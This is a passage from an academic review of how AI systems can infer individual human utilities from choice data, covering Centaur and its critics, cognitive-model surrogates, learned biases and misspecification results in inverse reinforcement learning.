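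Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, kept the transcripts unchanged and replaced Centaur with other language models, which were given a description of the two-step task's structure but no training on the task. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like output the "ascription fallacy". Their result is good evidence against that inference, but it comes from a single task and doesn't show that Centaur ignores payoffs.

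In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) criticise Centaur for being too flexible. A psychological theory rules out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict this if its training data contained it. Orr and colleagues also point out that people did the original experiments, often with pictures and time limits, while Centaur received text versions that nobody had tried on people.

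Both points matter more for explanation, which Orr and colleagues care about, than for prediction. But flexibility is also a problem for value learning, because a human model that can fit any behaviour does not narrow down what the person wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows.

Other critics looked for behaviour that no person could produce. In the news article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, O'Grady (2025) reports that some cognitive scientists doubt whether Centaur imitates human thinking and whether its results will generalise.

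### Masking what participants saw

Oh and Gobet (2026) ran the most extensive test of the shortcut claim in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. For eight of them, they then removed information from the transcripts in stages. The masked version, for example, replaces what the participant won or saw with "some points" or "a shape", but keeps the layout of every trial.

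To compare experiments with different numbers of options, Oh and Gobet calculate how much of the model's advantage over guessing remains:

retention = (log k − score after removal) / (log k − original score)

where k is the number of possible responses. A retention of 1 means that nothing was lost, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing. These are the averages over 27 experiments:

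| What the transcript contains | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices and layout, with stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

For a task with two options and an original score of 0.40 (lower is better), removing the instructions would raise the score to about 0.45. Masking the stimuli and feedback would raise it to about 0.73, which is worse than guessing.

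Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% of the total loss to masking the content of stimuli and feedback, 12.5% to removing the instructions and 11.7% to removing the layout. Their abstract describes the 75.7% as a share of the learned information. By their retention figures, masking removed an even larger share of that information, because retention fell from 0.84 to below zero.

This is strong evidence that the models normally use what participants saw and were told. It also reconciles some of the earlier findings. Instructions contribute little, as Liu and Ding reported. Choice history alone predicts well in two of the tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

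The test can't show how much could be predicted from past choices alone. A model with no useful information would have zero retention if it guessed at random. Negative retention means that the models made confident predictions that were wrong, probably in part because masked transcripts look unlike anything in their training data. A model trained only on sequences of choices would provide a fairer test of how well past choices predict later ones. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models, the largest of which is a fifth of Centaur's size.

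Some evidence about Centaur itself supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) compared Centaur with Llama on nine studies in which programmers read code and answered questions about it. Centaur's predictions were closer to the programmers' answers than Llama's. They also depended less on earlier trials and responses, and improved more when the transcript included information about the task.

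A model could still use the content of each trial but mistakenly treat the order of trials as meaningful, a concern that Oh and Gobet trace partly to Namazova and colleagues. Oh and Gobet tested for this by shuffling the earlier trials 50 times before each prediction. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from random sets of three objects, so the order shouldn't matter, and the predictions hardly changed. In the other, people chose between sooner and later payments, and the predictions did change, as they should when each offer depends on the previous answer. The models passed both tests, but only the odd-one-out experiment could have revealed the mistake, because the order of trials is meaningful in the payment experiment.

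### Small models and large ones

Centaur's size matters little for experiments it has trained on. Oh and Gobet retrained the 70-billion-parameter model and got a score of 0.524 on Psych-101. Models of three to eight billion parameters matched that score with adapters of the same width as Centaur's, and a model of 0.6 billion matched it with wider adapters. Fine-tuning improved the scores of the eight main models by 0.19 on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters improved them by only about 0.02.

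Model size matters much more in unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet tested the same eight models on eighteen experiments from Psych-201 that were not in the training data. Scores on familiar experiments ranged from 0.509 to 0.537. On the new ones, they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family did best.

On familiar experiments, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, which had 14 billion parameters, but only three did on new experiments. Most of the fine-tuned models were smaller than that model, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning made them worse. But an analyst facing a new kind of choice may do better with a large model that has never trained on psychology experiments than with a small one that has. Centaur's gain of 0.28 on new tasks suggests that a large fine-tuned model is better than either.

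Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how predictable behaviour is in the kinds of experiment the models were trained on. They regard estimates for other kinds of experiment as unvalidated.

### When a person's choices resemble no experiment

Suppose a man is deciding whether to sell the farm his family has owned for three generations. He will decide only once, the stakes are far larger than in any laboratory, and he has never made a similar choice. A fine-tuned model will still give a probability that he sells. The closest evidence on how far to trust that probability comes from the tests on new experiments, but those experiments are much more like Psych-101 than his decision is.

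Each participant in Psych-101 and Psych-201 appears in only one experiment, as Oh and Gobet point out, so the data contain no examples of how the same person's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. The model could not learn from them whether people who refuse coin flips also hold on to farms. It may therefore not help to have the man take part in a few experiments first and give the model his answers. A description of him is unlikely to make up for this, given how little descriptions helped in Psych-201. Psych-101 also has a strong bias towards people from rich Western countries.

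A parametric model has the same difficulty, since a λ estimated from coin flips may not apply to the farm. But the analyst can see and reject the assumption that λ carries over, whereas Centaur's prediction doesn't indicate which experiments it relies on.

An analyst can still run two checks before using the prediction. The first is to test whether the model predicts large decisions the man has already made better than an untrained model of the same size does. The second, adapted from the masking experiments, is to change the sale price in the description, or add that a daughter wants to take over the farm, and see whether the predicted probability changes. If it hardly changes, the model is not responding to the things he may care about, and its prediction cannot be used to infer his utilities. It would then be better to ask him directly about the price and his daughter.

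## Getting a utility out of a pooled model

To help the man with the farm, an AI system needs to know how much he wants to keep it, but a pooled model gives only the probability that he sells. Even a perfect prediction doesn't separate what he wants from the errors he makes, because every reward function fits his behaviour under some planner.

Running the softmax rule backwards, by taking the log-odds of each predicted choice as a difference in utility, counts every systematic error as a preference. In the earlier example, someone with a = 0.88, γ = 0.61 and β = 1 picks a 5% chance of $100 over a sure $8 with probability 0.79. The log-odds give the gamble an advantage of 1.3, but by her own utility curve and the true probability, the gamble is worth 2.9 and the $8 is worth 6.2. If she overweights the 5% by mistake, this method gets the direction of her preference wrong, even though the prediction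 was exact.

### What averaging does

Models that predict the share of people choosing each option can also imply a utility difference that fits none of those people. Suppose two people choose between A and B many times. For the first, the scaled utility difference β × (u(A) − u(B)) is +2, so she chooses A with probability 0.88. For the second, it is −1, so he chooses A with probability 0.27. The pooled rate is 0.57, which implies a scaled difference of 0.30. This is well below the first person's value, has the wrong sign for the second, and is lower than their mean of 0.5.

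The pooled figure is too low because choice probabilities can't rise above 1, however strong the preference. If the first person's difference grew from 2 to 6, the mean would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, but the pooled rate would rise only to 0.63, which implies a difference of 0.55. Collecting more choices makes the pooled rate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

The noise in a pooled model may reflect differences between people rather than error. Economists often use a random utility model, which *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes as a public utility that everyone shares plus a private utility that differs from person to person. If the private part follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the share of people choosing each option follows the softmax formula. If A is chosen 57% of the time,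 this could therefore be because everyone wavers, or because 57% of people always choose A and 43% always choose B. In the second case, nobody makes a mistake, β measures how much people agree, and an assistant that gave everyone A would override the real preferences of 43% of them.

Several choices from each person are enough to tell these cases apart. A network can also take a person's earlier choices as input, as Centaur does. This improves its predictions for that person, but its output is still not a utility.

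### Building the utility into the network

One remedy is to have the network assign each option its own utility, then convert the utilities into choice probabilities with a softmax rule. Peterson and colleagues' model with a learned utility curve does this, and it predicted the majority's choice only slightly less often than their unconstrained network.

When each person has made only a few choices, a Gaussian process can replace the network. It is a probability distribution over utility functions, usually one in which similar options tend to have similar utilities. Each choice narrows the distribution, but it stays wide for options unlike any the person has faced, so an assistant can tell which options it needs to ask about. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also covers people who can't tell apart options with close utilities and people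 with several conflicting utilities.

Both methods let the utility take a flexible shape but keep a simple choice rule. If people distort probabilities and the rule has no term for it, the utility curve absorbs the distortion, just as the exponent did under expected utility. A more realistic choice rule would solve this, but such rules can be very slow to compute.

### A fast stand-in for a slow cognitive model

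*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu et al., 2024) gives a hypothetical example that softmax can't explain. People choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee, and 70% pick Paris while 30% pick London. The travel agent then adds a second London trip without the coffee, and 40% now pick London with coffee. Under softmax, a new option can only lower the share of people who pick each existing one, so an analyst who relied on it would have to conclude that people had started to like London more.

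A cognitive model by Howes and colleagues explains the change while keeping utilities fixed. In this model, people have only a rough estimate of each option's utility, and they also compare the options attribute by attribute, sometimes wrongly. They combine the two kinds of evidence and pick the option with the highest expected utility. London with coffee has evidence in its favour because it clearly beats London without coffee.

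To fit this model, the analyst has to average over all the evidence a person might have had in mind and, for each possibility, average again to get the expected utilities. De Peuter and colleagues train two neural networks to replace these calculations. The first estimates the expected utilities from the evidence. The second, called CRCS, takes the options, a set of utility parameters w and a set of error parameters θ, and returns the probability of each choice. Both networks train on simulated choices. The analyst then applies Bayes' rule to human choices to estimate w and θ together.

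The utilities can be inferred separately from the errors because the cognitive model represents the two separately. The approximation is fairly good. On sets of three options, the first network ranked the expected utilities in the same order as the slow calculation 92% of the time.

The next table shows how badly each model predicted human choices, so lower numbers are better. The linear context model is a softmax model in which the importance of each attribute depends on the average attributes of the available options. The last column shows results for CRCS with the same mechanism added.

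| Dataset | Softmax | Linear context model | CRCS | CRCS with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

CRCS beat softmax on every dataset, but the simpler context model beat CRCS on two. We can also learn little about utilities from these scores, because only the hotel and car choices depended on what people wanted. In the other tasks, participants judged which voting district was most compact and which rental property was the best value for money.

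Another problem with the version with context is that its attribute weights change with the options. They equal w + A × (average attributes of the options), where A is a matrix learned from the data, so w alone applies only when every average is zero. If the average hotel rating is never close to zero, w doesn't describe any real choice, and measuring ratings from a different starting point would change w. The analyst has to pick a reference set of options before giving an AI system a single set of utilities.

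### Learning the human model itself

CRCS works only if people err in the way the cognitive model assumes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried to learn the errors from data. It gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A system that attributed the delay to a weakness for immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that she could write it again.

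They tested the idea on simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One person planned optimally and five had biases: short-sightedness, overconfidence, underconfidence, and the Naive and Sophisticated forms of time inconsistency. Another six were noisy versions of these. The planner was a neural network that took a map and its rewards and returned the probability of each move.

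Shah and colleagues compared two ways to train it:

- With known rewards, the network learns from 7,000 examples how a person turns rewards into moves. The method then holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards in 1,000 further examples until the predicted moves match the person's.
- Without known rewards, the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner. The method then adjusts the network and the rewards together. The starting point builds in the assumption that people are close to optimal.

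The score is the true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Averaged over the twelve kinds of people, the first method scored 89.5% and the second 86.4%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when it assumed softmax noise and 67.0% when it assumed optimal choice.

Shah and colleagues also tried the second method without the optimal starting point, so that it only had to match the observed moves. This version predicted moves in new grids better than any other method, for all twelve kinds of people. For the optimal planner, it got 72% of moves right, compared with 62% for the method with known rewards. But the rewards it inferred earned 2.6% of the maximum. An analyst who picked the method with the best predictions would have gotten almost useless rewards.

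Learning the planner lost some accuracy because the network only approximates planning. Replacing the network with an exact planning formula raised the score for the optimal person from 86.9% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support that only for the people without random noise, for whom the exact formula averaged 96% and the method with known rewards 87%. For the noisy people, the exact formula averaged 48% and the learned planner 92%. Better networks should also reduce the loss.

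Known rewards are harder to obtain for real people. Paid laboratory tasks could supply them if the analyst assumes what money is worth to each participant. The method also requires people to make the same errors in the tasks with known rewards as in the others. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption. Eckstein and colleagues found that people's learning rates changed greatly from task to task, which suggests that the assumption often fails.

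### Fixing the reward to measure the bias

Knowing the rewards can also help an analyst measure a bias in a form that people can read. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a general framework for this. The analyst writes down a planner whose parameters cover what a person wants, what they believe and how they decide, then fixes some of these by assumption and estimates the others. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that there are no biases and estimates the utility. An analyst studying doctors could instead fix the utility and estimate how flexible the doctors' decisions are, or how optimistic their beliefs are. Jarrett and colleagues accept that the analyst has to fix something, but it need not be perfect rationality. They favour short formulas, arguing that nobody can interpret a neural-network planner.

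Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, treat the reward as known and infer what a driver overlooks. In their simplest test, a simulated driver earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car or 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The driver plans using a simplified picture C of the road that leaves some objects out:

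P(C) ∝ exp(value of driving by C − number of objects in C + bias)

The first term makes drivers likely to notice what matters, and the second makes them leave out what doesn't. The bias raises or lowers the chance of noticing a type of object. With a bias of −10 against noticing ice, the driver crosses the first of two icy patches and avoids the second, but with a bias of −100, the driver crosses both. An observer who assumed the driver noticed everything could conclude that this driver doesn't mind the risk of a crash.

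The observer can't see which picture the driver had in mind, so the likelihood of a journey is a sum over all possible pictures, each weighted by P(C). The estimated biases are those that maximise this sum. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with 125 journeys each and tried to recover their biases. The estimates were good for cones and worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers tend to notice one whatever their bias, so their behaviour contains little evidence of that bias.

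The result is a list of biases, not utilities. An analyst could measure someone's biases on a task where the reward is known and hold them fixed while inferring the reward on another task, but this again assumes that biases carry over between tasks. Banerjee and colleagues also applied their method to real traffic scenes, but with artificial drivers.

### Starting a network from a theory

Pooled models normally need a lot of human data. Bourgin and colleagues reduced the amount with a technique they call cognitive model priors. They first trained a network on BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 generated gamble problems, then trained it on real choices in steps small enough to preserve most of what it had learned.

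The theory makes up for a shortage of human data but adds almost nothing when data are plentiful. On the problems from the 2015 competition, the squared error (multiplied by 100, as are all errors here) was 7.39 for a similar network trained only on the human choices, 0.99 for BEAST and 0.53 for the pretrained network. With 1% of the choices13k training problems, pretraining reduced the error from 3.9 to 1.6. With all of them (about 10,400), the error was 0.947 without pretraining and 0.945 with it.

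This technique doesn't help extract a utility. BEAST has no utility curve, and a network pretrained on prospect theory would have no single number corresponding to λ. Bourgin and colleagues acknowledge that they give up some interpretability. They suggest that other researchers could reuse the network if it encodes a general value for each gamble. It now seems less likely to encode such a value, since Peterson and colleagues found that predictions are best when a gamble's value depends on the alternative. The network is also trained on the share of people who chose each gamble, so the averaging problem remains.

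### Using the network to correct a theory

A network that predicts well can still show where a formula goes wrong. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose comparing a theory with a network's predictions instead of with the data. For each choice problem, let f be the true share of people choosing an option, y the observed share, g the theory's prediction and f̂ the network's. If the observed share has random noise with variance σ², then on average

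(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²
(f̂ − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²

Both lines begin with the theory's true error, which the researcher wants to find. The network is the better guide when its two extra terms add up to less than σ². For example, if 25 people answer each question and opinion is evenly split, σ² is 0.01. A network that is typically wrong by 5 percentage points adds 0.0025 if its errors are unrelated to the theory's.

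Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 15.2 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online survey about which pedestrians a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid both groups. Their formula gave each type of character a utility, added these up on each side, and subtracted penalties for swerving and for pedestrians crossing illegally. A softmax rule turned the totals into choice probabilities.

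The largest gap between the formula and the data was in a dilemma with four people on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. Of 649 participants, 99.4% chose to kill the people, whereas the formula predicted 12% and the network 17%. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% of participants made that choice, so the 99.4% was probably noise, and changing the formula to fit it would have been a mistake.

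The gaps between the formula and the network were more useful. The largest were in dilemmas between people crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. In one dilemma, the formula predicted that 70% of respondents would kill the people and the network predicted 27%, close to the actual 30%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours humans over animals. Four rounds of such changes raised the formula's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. The team also ran new experiments to test three of the patterns they had found. Almost all the predictions held, including that people would save criminals over dogs less often than they would save other humans over dogs.

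This method shows that the formula lacks a term, but not whether the term belongs to people's utilities or to their errors. One confirmed pattern concerns crossings without a signal. If the car was heading for a pedestrian whom participants valued less, such as a large person rather than an athlete, they treated that pedestrian almost like someone crossing illegally. They gave the more valued person the benefit of the doubt. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is motivated reasoning. If they are right, the term describes an error, and a car that maximised the formula's total would repeat that error. The formula also has one set of utilities for the whole population.

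In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automate most of this work. Centaur identifies predictable choices that a formula predicts poorly, and a language model rewrites the formula's code to predict them better. The researchers tested this on an experiment in which people used ratings from four experts to judge which of two products was better. They scored the models by the Akaike information criterion, which is similar to the Bayesian information criterion (lower is better). After five rounds, the formulas averaged 80.7. The best formula, which gives extra weight to the most reliable expert, scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

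This was one task, and a short formula was already known to match Centaur on it. The weights measure how much people trust each expert, not what people want. If Centaur uses a shortcut in some other task, the language model will also write that shortcut into the formula.

### Having a language model write the formula

Language models can also write a cognitive model from scratch. In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) present GeCCo, a method that gives a language model the task instructions, some participants' data and a template function. The language model then proposes formulas as computer code. They used three language models on tasks in decision making, learning, planning and working memory, and report that the resulting cognitive models rival or surpass the best published ones. *Modeling individual differences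 in learning and memory using large language models* develops an approach in which each person can have a different formula.

Code is easier to read than a network's weights, but a program can fit the data well and still be a bad model. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a program that predicts a choice from outcomes the person hadn't yet seen. The paper's system, DisCo, catches this by scrambling the later data and checking that the earlier predictions stay the same. It also looks for parameters whose estimates are strongly correlated or hardly differ between people, and asks the language model to remove or merge them.

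DisCo's formulas scored better than standard ones on new participants in all three tasks Kwon and colleagues tried. In a planning task, the Bayesian information criterion averaged 221 for formulas that started from a standard model, compared with 255 for the best standard model. Without the check for impossible programs, the fitted parameters were less consistently related to other measures of people's cognition.

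These checks remove programs that cheat and parameters that duplicate one another, but they can't show whether a term belongs in the person's utility or elsewhere in the model. Suppose a program adds a bonus to the value of any option the person has rarely tried. The language model might name the bonus "novelty preference" or "exploration", and the program's predictions would be the same either way. But an assistant that already knew every payoff would keep offering the person unfamiliar options if the bonus were named "novelty preference", and would stop if it were named "exploration".

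### Choosing between the approaches

The most promising combinations for an assistant that serves one person keep a separate term for that person's utilities. Pooled data can then determine the form of the choice rule and supply starting values, and the person's own choices can set the utilities. The last column of the table covers all the combinations above, so some of its entries depend on the method.

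| | Parametric model | Pooled model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Tens to hundreds of well-chosen questions per person | Thousands of problems, or many experiments | Pooled or simulated data to build the model, then choices from each person |
| Prediction | Good where the formula suits the task | Usually best on tasks like those in training | Sometimes as good as a pooled model |
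| Transfer to new tasks | Assumes that parameters carry over, which the analyst can see and question | Unreliable far from the training data, with no sign of which data a prediction relies on | Little tested with real people |
| Individual utilities | Yes, with enough choices from the person | No, even when it predicts individuals well | Yes with CRCS fitted to each person; no with cognitive model priors |
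| Identifiability | Simulation can test it, once the analyst has assumed a form for the errors | Predictions alone don't identify utilities | Requires known rewards, near-optimal choice or a fixed form for the errors |
| Uncertainty | A range for each person's utilities, if the formula is right | A probability for each choice, but no range for utilities | A range for utilities with CRCS or Gaussian processes; none with cognitive model priors |

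## How much a wrong human model distorts the result

Every human model is inexact, and its errors distort the inferred utilities. In the earlier example, an analyst who left out probability distortion mistook a slightly cautious person for someone who loves risk. Careful analysts can hope to avoid an omission that large, but their models will still have some errors, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct utilities.

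Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two theorems about how errors in the human model affect the inferred preferences, one discouraging and one encouraging. They represent a person's utilities as a list of numbers θ, which they estimate by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

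The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of observed choices, there could be a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's, but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half its maximum.

Suppose people set a dial between 0 and 1. Those with θ near 0 like low settings and those with θ near 1 like high ones, so an observer who sees the dial at exactly 1 infers that θ is near 1. But people with θ near 0 might have an odd habit that makes them a billion times more likely to choose settings in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they still choose it less than once in a thousand times, so the habit hardly changes their overall behaviour. However, they are then far more likely than people with θ near 1 to set the dial to exactly 1, so an observer who knew about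 the habit would draw the opposite conclusion.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to sit at exactly the actions in the data.

### When small errors stay small

The encouraging theorem gives a limit:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

It assumes that a single θ best fits the person's choices. It also assumes strong log-concavity, meaning that the log of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards by at least c everywhere.

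The divergence is how much worse the assumed model fits at the true θ than a perfect model would. With unlimited data, the inferred θ is the one that fits best, and it can fit better than the true θ by at most the divergence. Strong log-concavity means that if the true θ is a distance d from the inferred one, it fits worse by at least (c/2) × d². So (c/2) × d² can't exceed the divergence.

Suppose the utility gap between two options is 1 and the person's β is 0.8, but the observer assumes β = 1. The person picks the better option 69% of the time, while the model predicts 73%, a divergence of 0.0042. The observer infers a gap of 0.8, an error of 0.2. If the gap must lie between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the theorem limits the error to 0.28, close to the actual error. If the gap could be anywhere from −5 to 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 1.1, more than the gap itself. Very lopsided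 choices again loosen the limit, because their probabilities hardly change with the utilities.

Strong log-concavity can also fail. Hong and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

For particular biases, the guarantee can be too loose to help. In one of their simulated tasks, the discount factor is 0.98, there are five actions, and the largest reward is 3. If the person's real discount factor were 0.97, their upper bound on the divergence would be 500. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how large the errors usually are.

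In that task, a simulated person crosses an 8 × 4 grid towards a goal worth 3. They can stop early at a waypoint worth 1 or get stuck in lava worth nothing, and 30% of moves go astray. The observer assumes the person is a softmax chooser with accurate beliefs and picks the goal's reward from 64 values between 1 and 4. The simulated people either underestimated how often moves go astray or discounted the future too steeply. In all three layouts, small divergences from the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

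Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power, and others were still learning.

They also recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached an off-centre pad. The observer's model mixed the imitation network with a near-optimal pilot, and the observer located the pad more accurately as the network's share grew. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the observer had to infer only one number, and each increase in the network's share brought the whole model closer to the correct one. In practice, a change to a model may improve it in one respect and make it worse in another.

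### Assuming softmax when the error is systematic

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated larger errors. They started from the standard formula for the value of a situation s to a rational planner:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, r is the reward for reaching it, and γ is the discount factor. They then changed one part at a time.

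| Part altered | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Softmax noise |
| Probabilities P | Misjudging how random events are; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Loss aversion, with less sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding later value | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Discounting too steeply; planning only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

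In tests on 20 random tasks with 64 possible reward functions each, an observer who assumed softmax noise when the human's bias was systematic did far worse than one with the correct model. Such an observer could even do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

In one example, a short-sighted person moves around a 5 × 5 grid with holes and two rewards, planning at most four steps ahead. She walks to the nearer reward because the other is more than four steps away. An observer who models her choices with softmax concludes that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one, but the far one played no part in her decision.

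Suppose each reward is a whole number from 0 to 4, with all 25 combinations equally likely at first. The near reward is really 1 and the far one 4. If we ignore discounting and stray moves, a softmax observer with β = 10 who sees her choose the near reward cuts the probability of the true combination from 1 in 25 to less than 1 in 100 trillion. An observer who knows her planning horizon learns only that the near reward is worth more than 0.

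Now suppose she starts from a square within reach of both rewards and goes to the one worth 4. The softmax observer has seen her choose each reward once, so it is now almost certain that they are equal. An assistant with these beliefs would have almost no basis for choosing between them, and picking at random would earn her 2.5 on average. The better-informed observer discounts the first walk and gives a probability of 75% to the far reward being larger, so it sends her to the reward worth 4.

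An observer who thought she planned three steps ahead would also realise that the far reward was beyond her horizon, so the observer doesn't need to know her exact horizon. Chan and colleagues found that in many of the random tasks, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong size still made much better inferences than one who assumed softmax. Confusing steep discounting with a short planning horizon also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

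### When irrational people reveal more

A rational person's choices can reveal less about her preferences than a biased person's. In the same kind of grid, a rational person takes the long way round a hole to a reward of 4, whether the nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so her route reveals its value.

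Chan and colleagues also prove that softmax noise can help inference, because someone who always takes the better option never reveals how much better it is. In the random tasks, 30 observed steps revealed more about a biased person's preferences than about a rational planner's, for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion.

They repeated the test with a simulated driver merging into traffic, who could have any of four levels of concern for speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, and the observer typically gave the right answer a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake, and the probability rose to 50%. The observer knew the planning horizon in both cases. The advantage of observing short-sighted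 drivers disappears without a precise model of their bias.

### Which errors a model tolerates

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which errors are harmless with unlimited data. Let g be the rule by which a person's rewards produce her choices, and f the rule the observer assumes. If her true rewards are R, the observer infers some R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). For the error to be harmless, R′ must always be equivalent to R. The observer's model must also be able to explain any behaviour the person could produce, and it must yield rewards equivalent to the true ones when it is correct.

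The weaker of the two senses of "equivalent" requires R and R′ to have the same best policies. A softmax model meets this standard if, in every situation, the person sometimes takes every available action but takes the best one more often than any other. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The daily smoker who wants to quit doesn't meet this condition, because smoking is his most common action.

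The stronger standard requires R and R′ to rank all policies in the same order. Under this standard, the only error the softmax model tolerates is a wrong β, which rescales the rewards without changing the ranking. But β must be the same in every situation, so this tolerance does not cover people who choose more carelessly when the problem is hard. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no errors under either standard.

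None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.9 and doesn't care whether she enters a certain room. An observer who assumes 0.91 can explain her indifference by a reward of 9,100 for entering and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving one step later, since 9,100 − 0.91 × 10,000 = 0. At her real discount factor, the total is 9,100 − 0.9 × 10,000 = +100, so a system acting on those rewards would keep sending her into the room.

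Wrong beliefs about probabilities have the same effect. If an action leads to two equally likely outcomes with rewards of 4,900 and −5,100, its expected reward is −100. An observer who thinks the probabilities are 51% and 49% calculates an expected reward of 0. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1. They prove that even the tiniest mistake about the discount rate or the probabilities can produce an error of about 0.5, which they regard as very large.

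This seems to contradict the experiments of Hong and colleagues, who found that small mistakes about these same things did little harm. The main difference is how many reward functions the observer considers. If no reward can be larger than 10, the trick with the room adds at most 0.1 per visit. In the grid experiment, the observer had to infer only one number between 1 and 4. Estimating a few parameters in a fixed formula is closer to that experiment, while letting every step have its own reward is closer to the worst case.

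The two papers also measure error differently. With β = 1, a utility gap of 0.001 gives a choice probability of 50.025%, and a gap of −0.001 gives 49.975%. Skalse and Abate treat confusing the two as a maximal error because it reverses the ranking. Hong and colleagues use squared distance, which makes it almost no error. Someone who barely cares loses little when a system reverses her preference, so squared distance is the better guide in this case. Skalse and Abate accept that such faint preferences are unlikely. Their other objections are harder to answer, because many reward functions usually fit the data equally well and nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical.

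### Discounting that changes over time

Even with the correct model, choice data may not narrow down a person's preferences enough if their discounting isn't exponential. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. She divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t.

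before buying: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1
at the gym: −16 + 30/2 = −1

Going home is worth 0 at either point, so at first she wants to buy the membership and exercise, but once she is there she no longer wants to exercise. A Naive person buys the membership and goes home, a Sophisticated person never buys it, and a resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can't work out the best policy under exponential discounting, even with unlimited data and knowledge of which kind she is, how she discounts and her β. Whatever her true rewards are, other rewards produce the same behaviour but have different best policies. This holds in nearly every task with a limited number of steps, unless the exponential discount factor equals the weight she puts on the next step (here, one half).

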